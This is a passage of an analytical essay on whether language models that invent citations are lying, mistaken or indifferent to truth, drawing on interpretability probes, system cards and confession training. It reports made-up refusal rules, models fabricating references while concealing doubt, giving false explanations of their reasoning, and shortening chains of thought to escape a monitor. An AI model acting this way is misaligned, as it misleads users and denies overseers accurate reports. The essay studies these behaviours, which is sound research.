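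Even a clear denial would not show that GPT-4 had doubted the title while writing it, as the misreporting view requires. GPT-4 had nothing to doubt while writing "Introduction to Operations Research", and any sign that the title was invented could have appeared only with the words "and Decision Making". The question may therefore have produced the doubt, much as people often notice a mistake only when they reread what they wrote. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better ways of generating text could reduce invented references without new training. This could be right even if the model knew nothing of the problem as it wrote.

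Newer models still vary in how consistently they repeat their errors. On short factual questions, the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used in 2026 removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but only about a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. Claude repeated its remaining wrong answers, as GPT-4 did with Hillier and Lieberman.

Better models could also make questioning less revealing. If developers train a model to leave out references it would doubt when asked, it will invent fewer, but it will tend to confirm the ones it still invents. The AUC for invented references could then fall even as the model becomes more reliable, and a larger share of its inventions could be sincere mistakes.

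## What the model's internal activations show

To find out whether a model had grounds for doubt while it was writing a title, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. Questioning the model can't show this.

### How researchers read and alter activations

A model passes every token through dozens of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for that token, and the model uses the final list to predict the next token. A single number is hard to interpret because it is usually involved in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across the list that appear when the text is about a particular thing. In Claude 3.0 Sonnet, Anthropic found millions of features, including ones for San Francisco, the scientist Rosalind Franklin and the element lithium.

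Researchers find features by training a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a few patterns at a time. They don't tell the network which patterns to look for. They name each pattern afterwards by reading the passages that activate it, so a label such as "known entity" is an interpretation.

To train a probe, researchers collect the model's activations on references they have labelled real or invented. They train the probe to separate the two groups, then measure its AUC on new references. A high AUC shows that the activations contain information related to the labels, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers strengthen or suppress a feature while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

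### A paper by Andrej Karpathy

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest look at a model's internal activations during a false citation. The研究 team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked it for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

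The Karpathy answer is a corrupted citation, because the paper exists and only the author is wrong. It is still useful here because Lindsey and colleagues could trace why Haiku answered one question and declined the other.

Researchers worked out the mechanism using simpler questions about sport. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when Haiku says it lacks information or questions a user's premise. Features that respond to almost any chat message switch on this group, so Haiku declines by default. The name "Michael Batkin" also activated features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.

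When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Haiku then outputs "basketball." Lindsey and colleagues also changed the features directly.

| Question | Change to the features | What Haiku did |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthened "known answer" | Named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
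| Jordan's sport | Suppressed "known answer" | Sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthened "unknown name" | Did not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthened "known answer" | Made up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppressed "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declined |

In the original Karpathy conversation, several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Recognising his name seems to have been enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though Haiku could not recall a correct paper. A famous deep-learning paper was then a plausible guess.

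This account is incomplete. The result in the third row of the table went against what Lindsey and colleagues expected, and they had to push the features far beyond their natural range to get clear effects. They traced the connections in a "replacement model" that only approximates Haiku, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The intervention results are more reliable than the traced connections because the researchers ran the interventions on Haiku itself.

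### Why the Karpathy answer looks like a mistake

Recognising the name had already weakened Haiku's signal for declining, so Haiku had little to override when it answered. When Lindsey and colleagues removed that suppression, the signal came back and Haiku declined. A liar registers that a claim is false and says it anyway, but Haiku was more like someone who recognises a face at a party, feels sure the name will come, and says the wrong one.

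However, for the sincere-mistake view to hold, Haiku must have been mistaken about the citation, and its mistake was about whether it could answer. Lindsey and colleagues call the ImageNet paper a reasonable guess, and they found nothing that works like a belief that Karpathy wrote it. Haiku may have been wrong about what it knew while having no view about who wrote the paper. If so, the no-belief view fits the citation, even though the answer began with a sincere mistake. The case is only moderate evidence against the strong form of misreporting, because Lindsey and colleagues were tracing the features behind refusals and not looking for a separate sign that the authorship was false.

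Most requests that lead to fabricated citations name a topic instead of an author. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics may also suppress the "can't answer" features, though their examples all concern people's names. If they are right, a request for cases on airline liability could suppress the default refusal because the subject is familiar, even if the model can't recall any.

### Known and unknown entities

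A few months earlier, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found similar features in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They later saw the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had each model fill in facts about them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

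They then looked for features that were active almost only on one group. The best ones worked for all four kinds of entity and were in the middle layers. One "known" feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while an "unknown" feature responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These altered titles resemble "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", which GPT-4 made by extending a real title. So a model's activations can mark a slightly altered famous title as unfamiliar, at least when someone else wrote it.

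Next, they asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined almost every question. When they altered the model's weights so it could no longer produce this feature, it declined far less often than before. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

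Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any chat training, so chat training seems to have linked an existing signal of familiarity to declining to answer. The signal also affects recall. Later parts of the model collect facts about an entity from the last token of its name, and they attended less to that token when the "unknown" feature was stronger.

The same features had much less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma leaned toward yes even for unknown ones, and strengthening the "known" or "unknown" feature changed the answer only a little. A model may therefore say yes even when its activations mark the name as unfamiliar.

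Ferrando and colleagues' most direct evidence for the misreporting view is a feature in Gemma 2B, an older chat model. They measured it just before the answer began, using only questions that the model went on to answer. The feature tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUC of 0.73. It also responds to news reports about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The feature therefore seems to reflect uncertainty that the model doesn't express in its answer. But its activity before right and wrong answers overlaps a lot. Ferrando and colleagues also used the feature to predict errors, so it isn't clear that it affects what the model writes.

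### Detecting invented entities in long answers

These experiments used short questions about entities the user had named, whereas in a fabricated citation the model supplies the name. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each token of a long answer as the model writes it. They worked mostly with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B and repeated the main results on three other models.

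Obeso and colleagues' prompts included about 1,000 that asked for references and 500 about landmark American court cases. They chose landmark cases because models often declined to discuss less famous ones. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date, citation or similar item in the answers and labelled it supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

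They compared two kinds of probe with three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, and entropy measures how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, an idea the indirect query also uses. The table gives the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

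| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The adapters are small trainable additions to the model that change the activations the probe reads, so the simple probe is better evidence of what the original model contains. The simple probe clearly outperformed every measure based on the model's output, which means the activations hold information about errors that those measures miss. But the AUCs for long answers combine all kinds of entities, so they don't show how well the probes detect invented citations.

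The labels are also noisy. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. If the labels on real answers were that noisy, even a perfect detector of false items could not score above about 0.82 against them, but the probes scored higher. The labels may be more accurate on real answers than on planted errors, or the probes may have partly learned to predict Claude's mistakes. For example, Claude may fail to confirm a real but obscure item, and a probe that responds to obscurity would be marked correct for agreeing with Claude.

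Obeso and colleagues also had each model read answers that the others had written. The AUC of each model's probe was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on these answers than on the model's own. A signal that one model computes while reading another's text can't be a record of the writer's doubts. The writer may compute the same signal about its own text, but most of what these probes detect seems available to any reader with similar training.

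### Probes trained on references

Little research has probed invented references specifically. Two preprints from 2026 do, each mainly on a single open model.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write 108,000 references on computer-science topics and checked each field against a bibliographic database, with a web search for unclear cases. They then gave Qwen2.5-32B its own references again, with tags around each field, and trained one probe each for the title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). On new topics, each probe distinguished right from wrong entries in its own field, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92. When they applied a probe to a different field, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to guessing.

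The probes found no sign of invention common to every field of a citation, though we might expect one if the model represented the whole work as invented. Part of the reason may be that the labels differ between fields, since a real title can come with the wrong authors. A probe trained on titles may also fail on lists of names simply because the model represents names so differently. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that the model has a single internal representation of the work as nonexistent.

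Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether a probe trained to detect false statements in general could also detect fabricated citations. He trained the probe on activations from Tülu-3-8B, an open chat model, using 4,026 true and false statements from two sets of general-knowledge and science questions. The probe had an AUC of 0.947 on held-out statements of the same kind. On 4,587 citations from the model's own answers, roughly half of them fabricated, its AUC was 0.434, no better than that of probes trained on shuffled labels. A new probe trained on citations reached an AUC of 0.886 on answers to questions left out of its training data.

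Tülu-3-8B's activations differ between real and fabricated citations, but not in the way they differ between true and false statements about science. This counts against the strong form of misreporting, on which the model treats the reference as false. It also bears on the uniformity condition for belief, which requires the same state to work across subjects. The evidence is limited, since Naboulsi used a compressed copy of one small model, and a probe may fail on citations just because they look different from short statements. Obeso and colleagues' probes carried over better, from factual entities to wrong answers in mathematics, though they were trained on a much wider range of text. Naboulsi says his result doesn't show that the model knows a citation is fake.

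### Unfamiliar or false

A probe that separates invented references from real ones may only be detecting which ones are unfamiliar to the model. Ferrando and colleagues defined "unknown" by what the model could recall, not by whether the entity existed. They also tested 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, and found that the "unknown" features were more active on these songs and the "known" features less active. These features would respond to a real but obscure court decision much as they would to an invented one.

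Familiarity may explain much of what probes can predict. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* that a model's internal states indicate whether it saw a query in training and whether it is likely to hallucinate in reply. They predicted hallucinations with 84% average accuracy across 15 kinds of task. Both results could come from one signal, since models make more mistakes about things they have rarely seen.

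The two studies of references don't rule out the possibility that a probe is detecting fame. The real references that a model writes from memory tend to be famous, as Niimi found for GPT-4.1, so a probe could do well by separating famous works from the rest. Naboulsi checked whether his probe was only detecting the difficulty of the question, and found that a probe trained to predict difficulty was barely better than chance at identifying fabricated citations (AUC 0.522). But he measured difficulty by how often a base model cited anything at all. That is a poor measure of how well known the cited work is, because a model can answer a question about an obscure paper by citing a famous one. Neither study compares invented references with equally obscure real ones.

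Unfamiliarity can still be a reason to doubt a title, but mainly for a speaker who made the title up rather than read it somewhere. So a signal of unfamiliarity supports the weak form of misreporting if the model also has some information about where the title came from. Nobody has yet shown that models combine the signal with that information.

### Whether the model uses the signal

Even if the activations signal that a citation is false, the signal could come too late to affect what the model writes. Chen and colleagues measured activations while the model reread a finished reference, so their results don't show whether the signal was present during writing. Naboulsi put each citation back in its original prompt and answer, which comes close to recreating the activations during writing because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. But he averaged them over the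 whole citation, and the signal may have appeared only in the last few words. Obeso and colleagues scored each token separately, but only after the model had chosen it.

Obeso and colleagues showed that the signal can be useful. They asked Llama-3.3-70B short factual questions and, whenever a probe's score for any token crossed a set threshold, stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". Without this monitoring, the model answered about 80% of the questions, and fewer than 30% of those answers were right. With monitoring, it answered fewer questions but got a larger share of them right. However, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

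The researchers improved the model's accuracy by adding this connection, so the original model had not been making full use of the information. We could call this misreported uncertainty only if information counts as the model's own even when nothing in the model uses it. A person whose pulse rises when they guess isn't hiding their doubt if they never notice their pulse. Obeso and colleagues also observed informally that some versions of their adapters made a model more likely to express uncertainty in its answers, which suggests that training can connect the signal to what the model says.

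The only experiment that altered activations while a model wrote full references supports a different conclusion. Chen and colleagues identified between 30 and 224 neurons per field, out of about 1.8 million, whose activity correlated with errors. When they multiplied the activity of the title neurons by four, the share of correct titles fell from 76% to 5%. When they switched those neurons off, it rose to 83%. If the neurons signaled doubt that wasn't affecting the output, strengthening them should have made the model decline or hedge, although the required format left little room for either. Instead, the model wrote more false titles, so the neurons look more like part of the process that produces errors.

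The improvement is less certain than the damage. The test used about 100 references, so the model got only six or seven more titles right, and switching off the corresponding neurons for year and venue made years and venues slightly less accurate. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered title accuracy to 60%, a surprisingly large drop for so few neurons, which may mean that the measurements are noisy. The published comparison doesn't include a test in which random neurons were made four times as active, so the collapse in title accuracy may be partly because making any group of neurons that active disrupts a model's recall.

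### Errors with no visible doubt

The sincere-mistake view is strongest for errors with no sign of doubt, such as the high-certainty errors in *HACK*. These favour a sincere mistake over misreporting, because a model can't conceal doubt it doesn't have. They don't rule out the no-belief view, because a process that ignores the truth can also produce one answer with high certainty.

A model's internal activations can show signs of uncertainty even when its output looks highly certain. In long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe found many errors that perplexity and entropy missed. But the probes missed errors too. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, the simple probe caught 65% of the hallucinated items in these answers, and the probe with adapters caught 72%.

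Even the better probe did not flag the remaining items, roughly three in ten. Some are probably correct items that Claude mislabelled, and a still better probe might flag others. The rest may be the few falsehoods that, in Guo and Li's theory, a model scores exactly like facts. Any invented references like this would be the best candidates for sincere mistakes. Researchers would need to look for invented references that a probe can't distinguish from equally obscure real ones and that the model confirms when asked in a new session.

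## What reasoning traces and confessions show

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which can show whether a model had doubts before it wrote a reference. Questioning the model can't show this, and neither can most probes. If a model writes in its chain of thought that it can't recall any real sources and then lists some anyway, it had doubts before it wrote them.

A chain of thought is text the model generates, so it may leave out or misdescribe what led to the answer. The same is true of a confession, which is a report on its own behaviour that a model writes after answering.

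### What OpenAI found in o1's reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests (OpenAI, 2024). In December, it published a second edition for the finished model, o1 (OpenAI, 2024). Both editions describe a search for deception, meaning cases in which the model knowingly gave users false information or omitted crucial information.

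OpenAI ran the search on about 100,000 synthetic prompts instead of real ChatGPT conversations. It used another of its models, GPT-4o, to read each chain of thought and final answer and flag any deception. GPT-4o gave a reason for each flag, and OpenAI sorted these reasons into categories.

| | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses checked | 102,443 | 102,443 |
| Flagged as deceptive | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
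| Intentional hallucinations | 389 (0.38%) | 43 (0.04%) |
| Unintentional hallucinations | 183 (0.18%) | not listed |
| Overconfident answers | 18 (0.02%) | not listed |
| Hallucinated policies | not listed | 91 (0.09%) |
| Other | 221 (0.22%) | 46 (0.04%) |

A hallucinated policy is a rule that o1 made up and then followed. In one case it refused to write a study plan for a university application on the grounds that this would be cheating. The "other" category mostly contains harmless cases, such as answers that were cut off.

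In both editions, OpenAI says the intentional hallucinations happened mainly when a user asked for references to articles, books, websites or similar sources, which the model couldn't easily check without a search tool. The model made up plausible ones instead.

OpenAI's definition of "intentional" changed slightly between the editions. In September, it required some evidence in the chain of thought that the model was aware its answer was incorrect. In December, it required evidence that the model was aware the information was made up. The September wording describes the strong form of misreporting, in which the speaker believes the claim is false. The December wording also covers a speaker who knows they are guessing but has no firm view on whether the guess is right.

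The percentages are shares of all responses, so they don't measure how often a request for references led to an intentional hallucination. If one prompt in a hundred had asked for references, and all the intentional hallucinations came from those prompts, that rate would have been about 38% for o1-preview and 4% for o1. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts asked for references, and synthetic prompts may not match what real users ask.

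### Why 92% accuracy doesn't tell us how many cases were real

OpenAI tested the monitor on a small set of deceptive and non-deceptive responses from o1-preview, and it classified 92% of them correctly. That figure isn't enough to estimate how many of the 43 cases were real, because accuracy combines missed cases with false alarms, and false alarms matter far more when real cases are rare.

A small validation set can't show whether the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses or only 0.01%. If half the responses in the set were deceptive and the monitor caught 84% of those, its accuracy would be about 92% at either rate. But if only 100 of the 102,443 responses in the main run were deceptive, the monitor would catch 84 of them, and the share of its flags that were correct would depend heavily on the rate. At 0.1%, it would also flag about 102 harmless responses, so fewer than half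 of its flags would be correct. At 0.01%, it would flag about 10 harmless responses, so 84 of its 94 or so flags would be correct.

The monitor can't have had a high false alarm rate in the main run. At a rate of 8%, it would have wrongly flagged about 8,000 harmless responses, but it flagged only 180 of o1's responses in total. It may also have missed real cases, so the true number could be higher or lower than 43.

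To estimate how many of the 43 cases were real, we would need the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI later reported the precision of a monitor it used on GPT-5. According to the think tank AEI, it was 81%, and the monitor caught 84% of real cases. The monitor flagged 4.8% of responses from OpenAI's o3 model and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. We can't apply the 81% to o1, because the monitor was different and precision tends to fall as real cases become rarer.

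GPT-4o had to decide from the text whether o1 was "aware" of inventing something, and the two examples OpenAI printed show that this can take a lot of interpretation.

### Brownie recipes and X-ray papers

The September example comes from a long conversation about brownies. After o1-preview gave a recipe with a few references, the user asked for more. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it should "provide actual or plausible links", and then that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It then gave twelve references that OpenAI says do not exist. One was a recipe for "Ultimate Fudgy Brownies" from the website Sally's Baking Addiction, with a link and a description of the page's baking advice. In the part of the answer that OpenAI printed, o1-preview introduces the references as helpful and gives no warning about the links.

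Unlike the earlier evidence, this excerpt shows that the model wrote about the problem before it gave the links. It didn't tell the user. But it wrote only about links in general and didn't note that any particular recipe was invented. Similarly, the New York lawyer in *Flycatcher* had doubts about his way of working rather than about each case. The excerpt therefore supports the weak form of misreporting better than the strong form.

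The comment was also about web addresses, not whether the recipes exist. Someone who remembers a real recipe but has to guess its address could write the same note to themselves, and would produce a corrupted citation.

In the December example, a user who had been discussing detectors asked o1 to cite papers. OpenAI says o1's chain of thought suggests it knew it could not make up or find references but gave some anyway. The printed excerpt contains no such statement. In it, o1 writes that it will provide references on the topics discussed, then lists them, starting with a 2018 article on focusing X-rays, attributed to "Souza, D. A. & Santos, R. F." in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*.

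OpenAI replaced an earlier part of this chain of thought with a one-line summary, so the evidence of awareness may be in the part it cut. The lines it printed are equally consistent with a sincere mistake. OpenAI also ran only a quick search for the first of the four references, and says that not finding the paper suggests the reference "may be a hallucination". The published evidence therefore doesn't firmly establish that these references were invented, let alone that o1 knew it.

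A third example, from September, shows the weak form more clearly, although it isn't about references. A user asked o1-preview for a word that fits six clues, each of which said that the word appears in a particular document. The model's best candidate was "Magic". It wrote that it couldn't be sure of this, considered telling the user that the word needed checking, and tried "Battle" and "Hope" as alternatives. It then answered that "Magic" fits all the clues, and claimed that one of the documents commonly discusses it. The model's doubt was about the specific answer, and it left out a warning it had already drafted. OpenAI counted only 18 such answers, but its category for them is close to the definition of misreported uncertainty.

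### Whether o1-preview knew the links were false

OpenAI found it encouraging that the monitor never caught the model trying to deceive users for any reason other than satisfying their request. Readers of the system card disagreed about whether the brownie answer fits this description.

Critics argued that the model knew that users who ask for references want real ones. One critic asked o1-preview in a separate conversation whether such users want working links or only plausible-looking ones, and it answered that they generally expect valid links. If it knew that, invented links could not satisfy the request as the model itself understood it. The critics suspected that OpenAI had trained the model with a grader that couldn't open links and so rewarded convincing ones, which is a version of the scoring argument.

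The opposing side replied that a model can know a web page's address without being able to open the page. Language models learn many addresses during training, just as people can often write the address of a Wikipedia article they have never visited. Sally's Baking Addiction is a real website with many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o treated the link as genuine when questioned about it. On this view, "plausible" could mean "probably right", and o1-preview may have believed that at least some of its links were real.

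The two sides are arguing about different parts of the definition of a lie. The critics' test shows what the model could say about users' wishes, which bears on whether it meant to mislead them, but it doesn't show that the model believed a particular link was false. The reply addresses that belief, but its evidence from GPT-4o is weak because GPT-4o is a different model, and models often confirm references that they or similar models have invented.

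The wording of the trace somewhat favours the critics, because o1-preview contrasted "plausible" links with "actual" ones just after noting that it couldn't retrieve the actual ones. But even if the model believed the links were probably right, its answer didn't disclose that it was reconstructing them. This supports the weak form on either reading, provided that the chain of thought contributed to the answer.

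### Whether the trace affects the answer

A model's chain of thought might have no influence on its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting sentences into the reasoning of three open models. They used 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and for each request picked an item that the model nearly always included, such as Einstein.

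The inserted sentences were first-person instructions to leave that item out. Some included a plausible reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others included an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Hao and colleagues collected 100 answers per request from each model in each condition, 45,000 in total. They then asked why the item was missing, and counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

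| Model | Kept the item: no insertion / extreme / plausible | Disclosed the reason: extreme / plausible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% / 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% / 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% / 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The insertions changed most of the answers, so text in a chain of thought can strongly affect what a model says. This makes it more likely that o1-preview's note about plausible links helped produce the links. The evidence is indirect because the researchers wrote the inserted sentences themselves, and an order to leave out Einstein is more forceful than a passing remark about URLs.

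A sentence in a model's reasoning can also affect the answer without being true. If a model writes in its chain of thought that it remembers a certain paper from a 2023 conference, it becomes more likely to cite that paper, whether or not it has any information about it. The experiment shows that models act on what is in their reasoning, but not that their reasoning describes what they know. Unless it does, we can't treat "I can't recall a real source" as evidence of doubt.

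The low disclosure rates are a reason to be cautious about asking a model to explain itself afterwards. Models that had followed the extreme instruction usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. At least some of them could still read the inserted text, because one answer that disclosed it described an "emotionally charged instruction" in a section hidden from the user. ChatGPT gave Schwartz its assurances in the *Mata* case in response to the same kind of follow-up question.

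Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-ups to 30,000 altered prompts, which suggests they asked it every time. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its answers to plausible insertions, so those answers had no omission to explain. If we count only the answers that left the item out, its disclosure rate could be as high as 63% instead of 35%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme insertions only from 5% to 7%, so the main finding holds for those.

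Hao and colleagues also report that activation patterns related to deception and flattery were strong while the models gave their unrelated reasons. They take this as a sign that the false explanations are systematic. But as with other features, the patterns' names are the researchers' interpretations, and the models may just have been giving the kind of reason people usually give for such a list.

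Traces may also overstate how much something influenced an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a review of cases in which a monitor flagged the model's reasoning for using a hint, but a grader found no effect of the hint on the answer. In many of them, the model explicitly referred to the hint and appeared to use it. OpenAI thinks the grader probably missed subtle effects, but can't fully rule out that the model claimed to be using a hint that made no difference. A model could likewise write that it is making up references when it is actually recalling real ones.

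### What a trace can leave out

A chain of thought that shows signs of inventing a citation knowingly is some evidence that the model was aware of it, but the absence of such signs is much weaker evidence that it wasn't. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually invented references without a chain of thought, so a reasoning model could also invent one without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Intentional hallucinations fell from 389 in o1-preview to 43 in o1. The finished model may have knowingly invented fewer references, or it may have invented as many and written about it less in its reasoning. The categories also changed between the two editions, so some answers might have moved from one category to another.

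OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines an answer as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took. This makes the count of deceptive answers depend even more on the reasoning trace. A fabricated citation that follows an uninformative reasoning trace doesn't meet the definition unless the model also falsely claims to have done something, such as searching for the source.

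OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, makes this problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. The change seems to have come quickly, since in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about the form or wording of its reasoning in only 0.3% of 10,000-character chains of thought.

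OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. In one test, merely telling Astra about a monitor sometimes led it to shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape detection. OpenAI says it is still investigating why this happens, and is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the chain of thought during training.

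OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of Astra hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. Neither point is very reassuring about references, because a secret code is useful for misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning, and making up an article takes very little.

A model's activations might reveal what its reasoning text doesn't. Betteridge, in *The worst of us*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview on episodes of misbehaviour by early versions of that model. Anthropic reportedly found that features associated with concealment were active during these episodes, and concluded that the model was aware of its deception even where its reasoning text left this unclear. This report is second-hand, and the misbehaviour was much more elaborate than inventing a citation. If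 the report is accurate, reading only the reasoning text can miss signs of awareness, though this conclusion again depends on what the features represent.

### What the 2026 system cards measure

The 2026 cards report on behaviour that is close to knowingly inventing a reference. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tracked "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Its earlier research had found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed it as deceptive. Going by the name, it is a way to avoid citing sources, so we couldn't tell from a low rate whether the sources a model does cite are real.

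The closest test of Astra is one that OpenAI calls "very simple". The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool isn't available. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message fails to mention this. At the highest level of reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. The brownie answer lacked the same admission. A model could pass this test by saying that the tool was unavailable and still give an invented source.

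OpenAI trained GPT-5-thinking on tasks it couldn't complete, some with deliberately broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In a test with broken browsing tools, 11% of its answers were deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's. This shows that rewarding candour can change what a model reports about its own limits, but not whether o3 had registered that the tools were broken and hidden it, or had carried on without registering it.

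OpenAI also had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of its coding agent, and a monitor labelled any misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's responses at the two lower levels of severity, compared with 19.5% of Sol's, and concealed uncertainty was among the categories that became less common. But OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. If Astra reveals less there, some of the decrease could come from uncertainty that it no longer puts into words.

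### Training a model to confess

Researchers can ask a model for an admission instead of looking for one in its reasoning. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to respond well to such requests. The results here come from a summary of their work, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, not from their paper, so they need confirming.

During training, the researchers sometimes rewarded the model for its answer alone, as usual. At other times, they followed the answer with a prompt for a confession, in which the model had to list the instructions and goals its answer should have met, say how well it had met them, and note anything ambiguous or uncertain. A separate reward model then scored the confession for completeness and accuracy. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 25% of the training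 included confessions.

The important design choice is that the model loses no reward by admitting a fault. Willison (2026) quotes four of the researchers, who compare the method to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. Unlike a person who uses a real tip line, the model is rewarded for the report and also keeps any reward it earned from the original misbehaviour. If a model had been hiding its doubts because admitting them would lower its score, this design should remove that incentive.

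The researchers ran twelve evaluations. In eleven of them, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. Five of the evaluations measured hallucination, with these average results:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of all cases and admitted it in 39.2% of all cases, so it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. It confessed in 50.2% of all cases, but in 11% of all cases it confessed without having hallucinated, so about 22% of its confessions were false.

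The four shares add up to only 95.3%, which suggests an error in one of them or a missing category. If the other 4.7% were all hallucinations that the model didn't admit, the share of hallucinations it admitted would fall to about 84%. If they were all false confessions, the false share would rise to about 29%. In either case, the model confessed far more often after hallucinating than after answering correctly, but someone who relied on its confessions would throw out many correct answers.

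### Earlier awareness or a fresh judgement

A confession, like a denial under questioning, could reflect a doubt the model had while writing or a new judgement it made on rereading the answer. Only the earlier doubt would show that the model had misreported its uncertainty.

The published figures fit quite well with the confession being a fresh judgement. As a test for hallucination, the confession has an AUC of about 0.86, close to GPT-4's 0.887 on Agrawal and colleagues' direct queries. GPT-4 answered those queries in new sessions, so it had no memory of any earlier doubt. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it shows that a model can reach a similar AUC by judging the text alone.

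The false confessions seem to support the same conclusion. A person who remembers which answers they made up has no reason to confess to the ones they didn't. But a model sometimes guesses correctly, and if it then admits to hallucinating, the researchers count the confession as false, even though the model was right that it had been guessing. This would be a much smaller problem with references, because an invented title almost never matches a real work. A false confession about a real article would therefore be better evidence that the model was judging the reference by how it looked.

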